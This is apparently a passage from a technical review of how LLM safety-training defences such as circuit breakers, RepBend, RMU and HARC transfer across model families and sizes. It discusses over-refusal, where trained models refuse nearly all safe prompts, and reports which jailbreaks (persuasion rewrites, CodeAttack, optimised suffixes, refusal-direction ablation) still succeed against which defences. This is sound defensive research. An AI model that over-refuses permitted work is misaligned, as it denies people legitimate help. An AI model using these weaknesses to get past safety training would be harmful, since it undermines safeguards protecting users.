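Circuit breakers cut the average attack score by 72% on Llama and by 19% on Qwen. Against PAP, which rewrites a harmful request in persuasive language, the score fell from 0.655 to 0.035 on Llama but only from 0.728 to 0.483 on Qwen. Against DeepInception, another jailbreak, the score rose slightly on Qwen. The training had little effect on Qwen even with the higher loss multiplier, longer run and second pair of layers. The Qwen model didn't refuse more safe prompts and lost little capability.

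Part of the gap arises because Qwen was harder to protect in general. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has no hidden-state term, cut the score by 84% on Llama but only 49% on Qwen. Circuit breakers, however, lost much more of their effect on Qwen than DPO did.

The team's changes for Qwen may also not have addressed the problem. They raised the loss multiplier and trained for more steps, but neither changes the balance between the push on harmful text and the preservation term. That balance may be wrong for Qwen if its hidden states have larger norms than Llama's. The team could have tested this directly by lowering the preservation weight or measuring the norms. They also left the learning rate at 0.0001.

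Their version of circuit breakers differs from the original on both models. They took the harmful set from WildJailbreak, whereas Zou and colleagues built their own, and they describe the adapters as covering only the target layers, whereas the original recipe covers layers 0 through 20. The method still worked on Llama with both changes, so neither change alone can explain the Qwen result, but they could still have made failure more likely on a harder model.

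### Why one version of RepBend refused nearly everything

RepBend nearly eliminated successful attacks on Qwen, but the trained model refused every safe XSTest prompt. Other teams found far fewer refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues, who developed the method, also trained Qwen2.5-14B, which still answered 99.6% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. When Wertheizer and colleagues retrained RepBend, XSTest refusals went from 3.6% to 3.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 8.0% to 9.2% on Mistral-7B.

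In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) used RepBend to train models from six families and reported cross-family results for five. The share of safe XSTest prompts answered in full fell on only one of the five models, Yi-1.5-9B, from 98.0% to 94.0%. On Qwen3-8B it rose from 94.8% to 96.8%.

The change to the Qwen family is unlikely to have caused the excessive refusals, because they also occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of a model on which RepBend was developed. The retrained Llama model refused 88% of safe prompts. The implementation is a more likely cause, since Chua and colleagues rewrote RepBend from the paper because the released training script was incompatible with their software.

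They say their version follows the published algorithm verbatim, but the loss they print squares two distances that the original leaves unsquared. Write $\Delta$ for the movement of a hidden state away from its old position. With the published weights, the two terms are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta_{\text{keep}}\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta_{\text{harm}}\rVert \quad\text{in the original,}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta_{\text{keep}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{in the rewrite.}$$

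Squaring makes each term's gradient grow with the movement. Suppose the harmful states have moved 20 units and the harmless ones 1 unit. The push and the preservation term are equally strong in the original, but squaring makes the push 20 times as strong as the preservation term, and the push keeps growing as the harmful states move further. The KL term keeps its old weight. If the code matches the printed formula, this could easily turn a moderate intervention into a runaway one.

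The rewrite may also lack a term if it follows only the RepBend paper. Wertheizer and colleagues, who used the released code, and Muhamed and colleagues both list a fourth loss weight, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is not in the paper's formula.

The origin of Qwen's step count is also doubtful. Chua and colleagues used 300 steps and describe this as matching the original paper's budget for each model. But 300 was the original number for Mistral-7B, and Yousefpour and colleagues tuned the number separately for Qwen2.5-14B, so Chua and colleagues appear to have applied Mistral's setting to Qwen. This probably didn't cause the over-refusal, because the Llama model had trained for longer and refused less.

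The capability scores are a clue to what went wrong. On Qwen, RepBend left accuracy almost unchanged on GSM8K's maths problems (80.8% before, 79.6% after) and HumanEval's programming problems (64.0% before, 64.6% after). But the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format, fell from 0.536 to 0.004. The MT-Bench chat score fell to 0.100, which is the lowest possible score if the team divided the benchmark's 1–10 marks by ten.

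A model that could no longer write coherent text would not solve maths problems step by step. Researchers often run GSM8K and HumanEval as plain text for the model to continue, but run chat tests through the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. If this team did the same, RepBend may have damaged Qwen's output only when the template is used. Running the maths problems with and without the template would show whether it did.

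### Four methods retrained on Llama-3 and Mistral

Wertheizer and colleagues compared AnchorRep with four other methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their transferred attacks were prompts they had optimised on other models, and they measured the garble rate on OR-Bench Hard.

| Training | Llama-3: transferred attacks | Llama-3: garbled | Mistral: transferred attacks | Mistral: garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
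| None | 1% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 77.1% | 1.0% | 22.1% |
| RMU | 1.0% | 0.1% | 33.9% | 0.4% |
| RepBend | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.1% | 28.4% | 1.8% | 33.6% |

RMU had almost no effect on either Llama-3 or Mistral. Attack rates after RMU were 1% on Llama-3 and 34% on Mistral, but the untouched models had nearly the same rates, and RMU changed refusals on OR-Bench by only 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. The gap between the two models therefore existed before RMU training. Without the table's first row, which shows the untouched models, RMU would appear to protect Llama-3 and fail to transfer to Mistral.

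RMU can change both of these models substantially. When Yousefpour and colleagues applied it to them, average success over eight attacks fell from 34.0% to 10.8% on Llama-3 and from 60.6% to 16.2% on Mistral. Chat quality also fell sharply, with MT-Bench scores dropping from 7.84 to 4.01 on Llama-3 and from 7.72 to 5.77 on Mistral. Both teams trained for 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, but Yousefpour and colleagues set the retain weight to 3, while Wertheizer and colleagues set it to 1,200, a value that had worked for removing hazardous knowledge. The teams' code and data also differed, so the weight may not explain the whole gap in results. Still, Yousefpour and colleagues saw a strong effect on both families and Wertheizer and colleagues saw none on either, which suggests that the problem was how RMU was ported rather than the model families themselves.

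RepBend's results on Mistral may also reflect its training settings. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral for 450 steps, the same number they used for Llama-3, instead of the published 300. RepBend keeps pushing the harmful states for as long as training continues, so the longer run moves them further. Mistral garbled 10.0% of its answers, compared with 0.1% for Llama-3. Nobody has repeated the comparison with 300 steps on Mistral.

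With the released code's default settings, the triplet loss made Mistral garble every benign answer. The team then switched to settings from the paper by Simko and colleagues, including a learning rate a tenth of the one used for Llama-3. This lowered the garble rate to 33.6%, but the MT-Bench score still fell from 6.38 to 4.02. The switch may have been incomplete, because the team's settings still list margins of 2 and 3, whereas the paper gives 500 and 1,500 for Llama-3-8B. The margins aren't comparable if the code measures distance in different units, which it may. If the units are the same, the loss would have stopped pushing representations apart much earlier than its designers intended.

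Circuit breakers used the same settings on both models, with the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of 10 and 20. All four methods trained on the same WildGuardMix data, which is fair for comparing losses but means that circuit breakers did not use their original training data. AnchorRep used weights tuned separately for each model and had no garbled answers on either. The comparison shows that these versions of the older methods worked poorly, but it is much weaker evidence about what those methods could do on Llama-3 or Mistral with as much tuning as AnchorRep had.

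### A sweep over six families

Muhamed and colleagues compared a broader set of baselines with their own defence, DDO, which edits a small number of weights to protect open-weight models from refusal feature ablation. They trained six existing defences on six model families with three settings each, and kept the setting with the lowest attack success. If attack success was still above 50%, they trained again for about twice as long. They also used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose settings, but none beat the best setting they already had.

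The paper's cross-family results cover four of the six defences on five of the six model families. For the sixth family, Llama-3, the main comparison uses checkpoints that other teams released. The table shows how often models with two of the defences gave harmful answers to direct requests and under ablation.

| Model | No defence: direct, ablation | Circuit breakers: direct, ablation | RepBend: direct, ablation |
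|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 27.0%, 84.9% | 50.3%, 0.0% | 44.3%, 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5%, 90.7% | 10.7%, 77.6% | 0.3%, 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3%, 66.5% | 1.3%, 65.0% | 0.0%, 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6%, 86.3% | 0.0%, 35.2% | 18.9%, 81.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 26.1%, 87.0% | 8.5%, 6.5% | 0.0%, 13.3% |

Circuit breakers had little effect on Qwen3 and Gemma-2, and RepBend had little effect against ablation on Mistral. On Yi, ablation attacks had a 0% success rate against both methods, but the trained models answered far more direct harmful requests than the original did, so an attacker would not need ablation. The 0% may come from damage that ablation does to the trained models' output. On Llama-3, where the team measured chat quality during the attack, the first round of ablation lowered MT-Bench scores from 7.69 to 4.00 for RepBend and from 7.73 to 5.40 for circuit breakers.

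For circuit breakers, the team tried three settings per model but varied only the loss multiplier, using 10, 20 and 40. Those runs should be nearly equivalent with an Adam-type optimiser, so this was little tuning. The number of steps seems to have mattered more. The team trained for 300 steps instead of 150 only if all three shorter runs left attack success above 50%. The reported GLM-4 result comes from a 300-step run, which implies that the extra steps cut attack success from over 50% to 6.5%. If the team had stopped at 150 steps, GLM-4 would have looked like another family on which circuit breakers fail.

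The search selected the other two defences by attack success alone. Latent adversarial training reduced ablation success to 0% on both Yi and Qwen3, but the Yi model then fully answered only 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the minimum. The Qwen3 model answered none of the safe prompts and scored 2.35. Also requiring a tolerable refusal rate would have ruled out both. The search used the same three limits on the disturbance for every family (4, 8 and 12, in the units of the model's hidden states), so the relative strength of the training probably varied considerably across families.

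ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during some training steps so that the model learns to refuse without it, also gave uneven results across model families. Attacks that ablate this direction still succeeded 57.6% of the time on Mistral and 52.9% on GLM-4, compared with 7.4% on Gemma-2. GLM-4's MT-Bench score fell from 7.78 to 2.84, although it fully answered 95.6% of the safe XSTest prompts.

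The sweep shows that a modest search often fails to find good settings on a new family, but it can't rule out that they exist, especially as DDO itself had 30 trials per model.

### Settings that carried over

HARC is the clearest success in these comparisons. The same settings worked on both models without lowering general capability. The average score over five tests went from 0.668 to 0.670 on Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 on Qwen. Chua and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds on each model and found little variation, whereas each rival method had only one run.

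A weakness of HARC carried over between model families along with its strengths. The improvement was much smaller against CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task. The score fell from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. Both models represent these prompts much like harmless ones, so there is little harm signal for HARC to connect to refusal.

Combining HARC with DPO was less reliable. Adding DPO after HARC lowered Llama's attack score from 0.092 to 0.015, the best result in the comparison, but raised Qwen's from 0.133 to 0.260. Two methods that each help on a new model family may still need to be tested together.

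Latent personality training, which also disturbs hidden states during training, is another favourable case. Its developers chose the target layers and the size of the disturbance on Qwen3-8B, then reused both settings on other models. The reuse is more informative because they couldn't have fitted the settings to those later models.

RepBend also had some success outside its original model families, using the same loss weights but a retuned learning rate and number of steps. Yousefpour and colleagues tested it on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful prompts, and found that attack success fell from 33.1% to 6.7% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 28.7% to 1.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Qwen still answered nearly all the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, but the share Gemma answered fell from 98.8% to 82.8%.

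### Refusal strength and hidden-state geometry

Yousefpour and colleagues suggest that RepBend produced more garbled text in Mistral than in Llama-3 because Mistral started out less safe, so its hidden states had to be bent more. The garble rates that Wertheizer and colleagues found for RepBend fit this explanation, setting aside the difference in recommended steps. In their circuit-breaker results, however, Llama-3 garbled far more than Mistral.

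The wider sweep doesn't support a simple rule either. Gemma-2 almost never answered direct harmful requests before training, and circuit breakers barely changed it. Mistral answered 40.6% of them, and circuit breakers reduced this to zero. Initial refusal strength still matters for choosing the training data and interpreting the results, since a low attack rate after training means little without the original rate for comparison.

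Model families differ in geometry, but these differences have not predicted success well. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the harm and refusal directions measured on the answer have a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. HARC relies on the two directions being separate before training, yet it lowered the attack score by 79% on both models. Chua and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need equally clean geometry in every family. They are also inconsistent about Qwen, describing its prompt directions as well separated in one place and as among the most entangled of five families in another.

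To measure where refusal depends on the refusal direction, Muhamed and colleagues removed the direction from one layer at a time and counted the layers where refusals fell by more than 10%. They found 42 such layers out of 48 in Yi, 26 of 32 in Mistral, 15 of 36 in Qwen3, 12 of 42 in Gemma-2 and 6 of 40 in GLM-4. Circuit breakers did best against ablation on Yi and GLM-4, the models with the most and fewest such layers. With five models and only 16 harmful prompts behind each count, a weaker relationship between these counts and circuit breakers' performance could easily have gone unnoticed.

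The weakness of circuit breakers on Qwen is the best candidate for a true difference between model families. Two teams found it independently, on Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, with different target layers, data and attacks. But both relied heavily on raising the loss multiplier, so both may have missed settings that work. It is reasonable to expect circuit breakers to do poorly on Qwen, but too early to say they can't work there until someone tunes the preservation weight and learning rate.

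### A changed end-of-text token

A recipe can also fail on a new model family because of the chat template and tokenizer, which differ between families and affect which hidden states the loss acts on during training. For example, the last token of the prompt may be the end of the user's request in one setup and a marker that opens the assistant's turn in another. A loss written for the end of the request would then act on the marker's hidden state, without any error message.

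The released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B shows that the tokenizer can distort a comparison even after training has finished. A chat model stops when it produces a token that the software recognises as the end of its answer. If the settings specify the wrong token, the software misses the end of the answer and continues generating text. The model then writes the user's next message and replies to it, as would be expected from its training data.

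That would explain the invented conversation turns that Wertheizer and colleagues saw in 75% of the released model's answers and traced to its changed end-of-text token. They also found its MT-Bench score anomalously high, which was one reason they retrained every rival method instead of using public checkpoints. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought circuit breakers improved chat quality.

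Two teams did not see the anomaly. Yousefpour and colleagues measured an MT-Bench score of about 7.7 for the released model, almost the same as for a copy they had trained themselves and slightly below the original Llama-3's 7.84. Muhamed and colleagues also measured 7.73 for the released model. Their testing software may have supplied its own list of stop tokens, which would hide the fault. A setting that papers don't normally list can therefore make the same weights score differently in two laboratories.

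The tokenizer probably doesn't explain every difference between the released model and its copies. In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, the released model answered 52.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while their copy answered 89.2%. Their copy had different training data, a higher loss multiplier and 50 more steps, any of which could have changed its refusals. Running the released weights with the original Llama-3 tokenizer and generation settings could separate the effects of training from those of the tokenizer and settings. If the invented turns disappear but the refusals remain, the refusals come from the training.

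The same swap is worth doing on any new family before changing a loss weight, as is printing the exact tokens at the positions where the loss acts. Each takes a few minutes. Running the ported code on a model from the original paper takes longer but is more informative. If the rewritten RepBend had been tested this way on Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, a refusal rate near 88% would have exposed the problem before anyone tried it on Qwen.

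## Applying a recipe to a larger or smaller model

Moving a recipe to a larger or smaller model in the same family avoids several problems that arise between families, such as a different tokenizer or chat template. It adds others, because a model's dimensions do not all grow in proportion to its size. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, has more layers than Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Entries in a hidden state (width) | Layers |
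|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8,192 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 80 |

### What changes with size

If the typical entry of a hidden state stays the same size, the vector's length grows with the square root of the width. Going from the 8B to the 70B Llama would then multiply the length by about 1.4. Real models can depart from this, because pre-training determines how large the entries become and each extra layer adds its output to the hidden state. Measured length is therefore a better basis than width for rescaling loss weights.

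At a fixed rank, adapter capacity grows more slowly than model size. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $r(n+m)$ weights, while the matrix itself has $nm$. HARC's rank-32 adapters have 84 million weights on Llama-3.1-8B, about 1% of the model. The same rank on the 70B model would give about 414 million, or 0.6%. A fixed number of target layers also covers a smaller fraction of a deeper model. Four layers are an eighth of a 32-layer model and a twentieth of an 80-layer one.

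A larger model may also detect a harmful request that a smaller one takes for harmless, which gives a hidden-state loss more information about harm to use. But it may follow an elaborate jailbreak that would only confuse the smaller model. Chua and colleagues state that larger untrained models comply more with jailbreaks, but their figures support this only for Llama, where the average attack score is 0.430 at 8B and 0.618 at 70B. For Qwen the average falls from 0.632 at 7B to 0.523 at 72B, and only one of the four attacks, CodeAttack, scores higher on the larger model.

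### Maximal update parametrisation

Maximal update parametrisation (μP) is the best-known theory of how to carry a learning rate from one model width to another. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used μP to transfer the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model got better results than the published GPT-3 model of that size.

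In a weight matrix with $n$ inputs, the optimiser Adam changes each entry by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size. Each output is a sum of $n$ products, and the changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. One step therefore moves an output by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. If the width doubles, the learning rate for that matrix must halve to keep the movement the same. μP applies rules of this kind to every matrix, along with rules for the size of the random starting weights.

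Several of its assumptions fail for the recipes in question:

- μP controls the random weights from which training starts. Fine-tuning starts from weights that somebody else has already trained, usually with unpublished settings.
- The basic theory varies width and holds depth fixed, whereas model families change both.
- It assumes that training updates whole matrices. In a LoRA adapter $BA$, the matrix $A$ has $n$ inputs but $B$ has only $r$. The argument for halving the learning rate applies to $A$ and not to $B$, and the recipes use one rate for both.
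- It assumes a loss whose scale does not depend on width, whereas a squared distance between hidden states grows with width if the entries keep their size.

Yang and colleagues also say that their method does not transfer regularisation settings such as dropout and weight decay. The weight on a preservation term is a similar setting.

Width doesn't explain the published learning rates either. Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3-medium both have 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 entries, yet Wertheizer and colleagues trained Phi-3 at ten times the rate they used for Qwen. μP is a reason to try a lower rate first on a wider model, but it can't determine what that rate should be.

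### HARC at 70 and 72 billion weights

Chua and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, applying HARC to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The table gives each figure before and after training, with the small models for comparison. CoCoNot is their second test of over-refusal, and capability is the average of five benchmarks.

| Measure | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
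| Average attack score | 0.430, 0.092 | 0.618, 0.064 | 0.632, 0.133 | 0.523, 0.148 |
| CodeAttack score | 0.350, 0.290 | 0.688, 0.242 | 0.417, 0.340 | 0.632, 0.438 |
| Refusals on XSTest | 10.9%, 3.5% | 4.8%, 6.5% | 9.1%, 2.6% | 0.4%, 3.5% |
| Refusals on CoCoNot | 7.4%, 8.1% | 2.0%, 7.4% | 9.4%, 4.2% | 2.7%, 14.8% |
| Capability | 0.668, 0.670 | 0.793, 0.795 | 0.714, 0.717 | 0.798, 0.785 |

HARC also protects larger models. On the 70B Llama, the scores for three of the four attacks fell below 0.01. The score for the fourth, CodeAttack, fell by 65%, although HARC had hardly reduced it on the small models. Perhaps the larger model detects more of the harm in a programming task, which gives HARC a signal to connect to refusal. The score before HARC training was also twice as high, so it had more room to fall. On the 72B Qwen, the CodeAttack score fell by only 31% and was still worse than that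 of the 7B model without HARC training.

The over-refusal results are less reassuring, because HARC reduced refusals of safe XSTest prompts on both small models but increased them on both large ones. On CoCoNot, the 72B Qwen model's refusals rose more than fivefold. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal at this scale as close to the original level, which is fair for Llama on XSTest but understates the increase for Qwen on CoCoNot. A loss weight of 10 on preserving benign outputs may be too low for the larger models, and a run with a higher weight would test this.

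The HARC paper also says that the method needs no retuning at a new scale, but its evidence concerns the choice of layers. The curves of layer score against relative depth overlap for the 8B and 70B Llama models. The plot marks four selected layers for each model, so the scoring rule and the number of layers stayed the same. The paper shows no such comparison for Qwen.

The appendix gives full training settings only for the 7B and 8B models. The only detail it adds for the larger models is that training and evaluation used two H200 GPUs instead of one. This suggests that the other settings stayed the same, which would make this fixed-value transfer, but the appendix does not confirm it. Anyone repeating the work should check the released code for separate configuration files.

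The layer rule's upper limit is four layers below the total, so its relative depth rises with the number of layers, from 87.5% in a 32-layer model to 95% in an 80-layer one. The rule chose layers right up to this limit on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may choose relatively deeper layers in a larger model. Copying the smaller model's relative depths could then give different layers from applying the rule.

HARC has an advantage in this kind of move because its hidden-state terms are built from cosines, so longer hidden states do not inflate them. Chua and colleagues tested no other method at 70B or 72B, so there is no comparison at those sizes with a loss that penalises distances. They also ran their ablation only on the small models, so it is unknown how much of the gain at 70B comes from the hidden-state terms and how much from training on written refusals.

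### The safety-direction penalty at 3B and 7B

In a smaller study, relative depth failed as a guide within one model family. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning with long written-out thinking. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

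Their remedy adds one term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\big((h'_\ell - h_\ell)\cdot s_\ell\big)^2$$

Here $s_\ell$ is a refusal direction of length 1, computed from the original model by comparing a standard refusal with a compliant reply to each of 520 prompts, and $M$ is the set of target layers. Like ProCon's penalty, this term penalises only movement along the refusal direction, but it averages over layers instead of summing.

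To choose $M$, they first fine-tuned each model without the penalty and measured each layer's drift as 1 minus the CKA between its original and fine-tuned hidden states. They then divided the drift on harmful prompts by the drift on harmless ones, so a ratio above 1 means the layer changed more on harmful prompts. The ratio peaked at nearly the same relative depth in both models, at layers 20 to 26 of 36 (56–72%) in the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of 28 (54–68%) in the 7B model.

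Training with the penalty at those layers gave different results:

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Relative depth | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | – | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20 to 26 | 56–72% | 18.7% |
| 3B | 19 to 32 | 53–89% | 10.0% |
| 7B | None | – | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15 to 19 | 54–68% | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15 to 23 | 54–82% | 19.3% |

In the 7B model, holding five layers in place also removed nearly all the movement in the five layers above them. In the 3B model, the layers above the penalised ones moved as much as before, so Zhu and colleagues extended the range upwards. A similar extension made the 7B model worse. Copying either model's successful range to the same relative depth in the other would therefore have selected layers close to a range that failed there.

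These results come from single runs, which may vary by about 8 percentage points. On the 3B model with the wider layer range, penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave harmful-answer rates of 10.3%, 18.0% and 10.0%. This unexplained variation is as large as the difference between the two layer ranges at either model size. The measurements of movement support the explanation for the 3B failure, but repeated runs would make it much firmer.

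The same sweep weakens the evidence that the penalty weight carries over. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5 at both sizes, but on the 3B model a weight of 0.01 gave even fewer harmful answers, 7.7%. A weight that can vary fiftyfold without obviously worsening the results is easy to transfer. They did change the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the training data between sizes.

The safety score for the successful 3B run counted 181 repetitive reasoning loops as refusals, out of 300 responses to harmful prompts. Of those loops, 56 contained some harmful content before they broke off. With the penalty, the 7B model wrote out its thinking in only 18% of responses, down from 60% without it. The same loss therefore restored the safety score in different ways at the two sizes. The study did not test for over-refusal or garbled output on safe prompts, so it does not show whether the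 loops also spoil ordinary answers.

The 14B model's rate of harmful answers fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 7.0% to 6.3% in one run and 4.7% in another with different settings. There was no damage to repair, so the team did not apply the penalty. If they had, a low rate afterwards would have looked like successful transfer.

### RMU and AnchorRep

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the target distance $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr and appear to have used 300 for both larger models, though the latter figure needs checking against their released commands. Width could not explain such a large increase. Yi-34B's hidden states have 7,168 entries against Zephyr's 4,096, which would make them about 1.3 times as long if the entries kept their size. Mixtral has the same width and number of layers as Zephyr. There is therefore no basis for scaling $c$ by parameter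 count.

AnchorRep's two 14B models, Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3-medium, gave no garbled answers on OR-Bench Hard after training. Refusals on that benchmark rose by 6.2 points for Qwen and fell by 1.0 for Phi-3. The protection is harder to judge because the original models already resisted nearly all the transferred attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues checked answers by hand and found that overall attack success fell after training from 1.14% to 0.95% on Qwen and from 1.34% to 0% on Phi-3, compared with a fall from 36.0% to 1.1% on Mistral-7B.

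Attacks that optimise the input vectors directly leave more room for improvement. AnchorRep lowered their success by only 4 points on Qwen and 8 on Phi-3, compared with 28 on Llama-3-8B and 42 on Mistral-7B. Their success on Vicuna-7B also fell by only 6 points, so size may not explain the difference. The team didn't train any model family at two sizes, and it used 16-bit arithmetic for the 14B models and 32-bit for the others, so its results can't isolate the effect of size.

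Wertheizer and colleagues expect four 80 GB GPUs to be enough to apply the defence to a 70B model, with 200 to 400 steps and less than 10% overhead over ordinary LoRA training. They did not train a model of this size, and their estimate covers memory and time but not whether the defence would work.

Shrinking the batch to fit a larger model in memory could also disable the method without any error message. With only two prompts in a batch, CKA always equals 1, because after centring the two points are mirror images in any model, so the repulsion term has no gradient. Wertheizer and colleagues enforce a minimum of two prompts, and someone who shrinks the batch should set a higher one. Accumulating gradients over several small batches does not help, because CKA is computed separately for each one.

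### How far the tests are from the largest models

The largest models in these experiments have 72 billion weights. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion, or about 14 times as many. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot calculate how those compare with the models tested here.

Kimi K2's size is ambiguous because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Only about 32 billion of Kimi K2's weights act on each token, fewer than in a 70B model that uses all its weights for every token. The RMU work includes Mixtral, an early and much smaller mixture-of-experts model.

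A hidden-state loss can be computed as usual on a mixture-of-experts model, because each token still has one vector after each layer. But changing that vector may change which experts later layers select, and adapters on experts that the harmful set rarely activates would receive little training. A first trial should therefore record routing on harmful and benign prompts before and after training, along with attack success, over-refusal and garble rate.

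A model's age matters as well as its size. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, and neither normally writes out long reasoning before it answers. The loops in the 3B model appeared only after training on such reasoning, so tests on short, direct answers could easily miss them.

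## Changing the harmful and benign training data

A recipe can fail even on its original model if the training data changes. More examples from the same source, examples of a different kind of harm, and a different set of harmless prompts each affect training differently.

### How the data enters the gradient

At each step, training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. For most of these methods, that gradient is a weighted sum of two averages:

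$$g = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} \nabla \ell_{\text{change}}(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N_k}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{retain}} \nabla \ell_{\text{keep}}(x)$$

Drawing new harmful examples from the same source doesn't change the expected value of the first average. It only adds sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_h}$. With 30 prompts, the noise in the average is a little under a fifth of the spread between single examples, so a small harmful set can be enough if its examples have similar gradients.

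A new kind of harm changes the expected value itself. If the harmful set omits that kind of harm, training protects against it only to the extent that the hidden states it produces resemble those produced by the harms in the set.

A different retain or borderline set changes the second average. Where the new set has a gap, little opposes the change term.

### New examples from the same source

AnchorRep's harmful set has only 30 prompts, which Wertheizer and colleagues drew from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions. To test whether the choice of prompts matters, they retrained each of their five models on four other samples. In the worst of the 20 runs, 5% of attacks succeeded, and the standard deviation for any one model was at most 1.9 percentage points.

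The test attacks also use AdvBench prompts, so this is evidence about new samples from one list. The list is also repetitive. Four of the 30 original training prompts concern stolen identities, and a new sample will probably contain close copies of them. A request for bomb-making instructions appears in both the printed training list and the test examples, although Wertheizer and colleagues describe their original training and test prompts as fully separate. A new random sample of 30 would share about six prompts with a test set of 100 unless the team excluded the test prompts first.

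RepNoise needs far more data. When Rosati and colleagues trained it on 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 unseen ones from the same source, the harmfulness score after the strongest attack was 0.10, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model. In a separate test against fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, RepNoise gave no protection when trained on 1,000 examples (a score of 0.73) and scored 0.68 when trained on 2,500. Only the version trained on 5,000 resisted the attack.

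### New kinds of harm

Wertheizer and colleagues also tested AnchorRep on HarmBench, whose prompts played no part in training. They built attacks on five models and tried each on all five defended models, making 2,500 attempts:

| Kind of harm | Attempts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 150 | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| Cybercrime | 325 | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Harassment | 150 | 10.7% | 2.7% |
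| Chemical and biological | 250 | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Illegal activity | 550 | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Misinformation | 425 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Copyright | 650 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Most of these harms are similar to ones in the defence's 30 training prompts, which include hacking, fraud, drugs, poisoning and political misinformation. Harassment is closer to a new kind of harm, and successful attacks in that category fell from about 16 to 4.

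AnchorRep didn't help with copyright prompts, which ask the model to reproduce protected text word for word. Only about four of 650 attempts succeeded before training, so there was almost nothing to prevent. The team, however, argues that the method didn't help because memorised text lies outside the hidden states it changes.

The results by model are less encouraging:

| Model | Success before | Success after |
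|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Mistral accounts for 49 of the total drop of 66 successes. On Qwen, successes rose from 27 to 32, which could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The two tables are also slightly inconsistent. The first implies 153 successes before training and 80 after, while the second implies 133 before and 67 after, although both should count the same attempts.

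An unusual weakness in Mistral may explain its large gain. These attacks append a string of optimised tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. On the original Mistral, suffixes optimised for one request also worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, often across different kinds of harm. AnchorRep cut this to 1.8%. On the original Llama-3 and Vicuna, reused suffixes worked less than 1% of the time. AnchorRep may therefore have protected Mistral against new harms by blocking a suffix that works on many requests, without making the model better at recognising harm.

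### Why CodeAttack gives HARC little to work with

The form of a request can matter more than its topic. CodeAttack hides ordinary harmful requests inside programming tasks, and HARC barely reduced its success on the smaller models. On harmful prompts, HARC's loss at each target layer is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the prompt's hidden states and the harm and refusal directions, and $m$ is a margin. Training raises both cosines together, and a similar term does the same for the answer.

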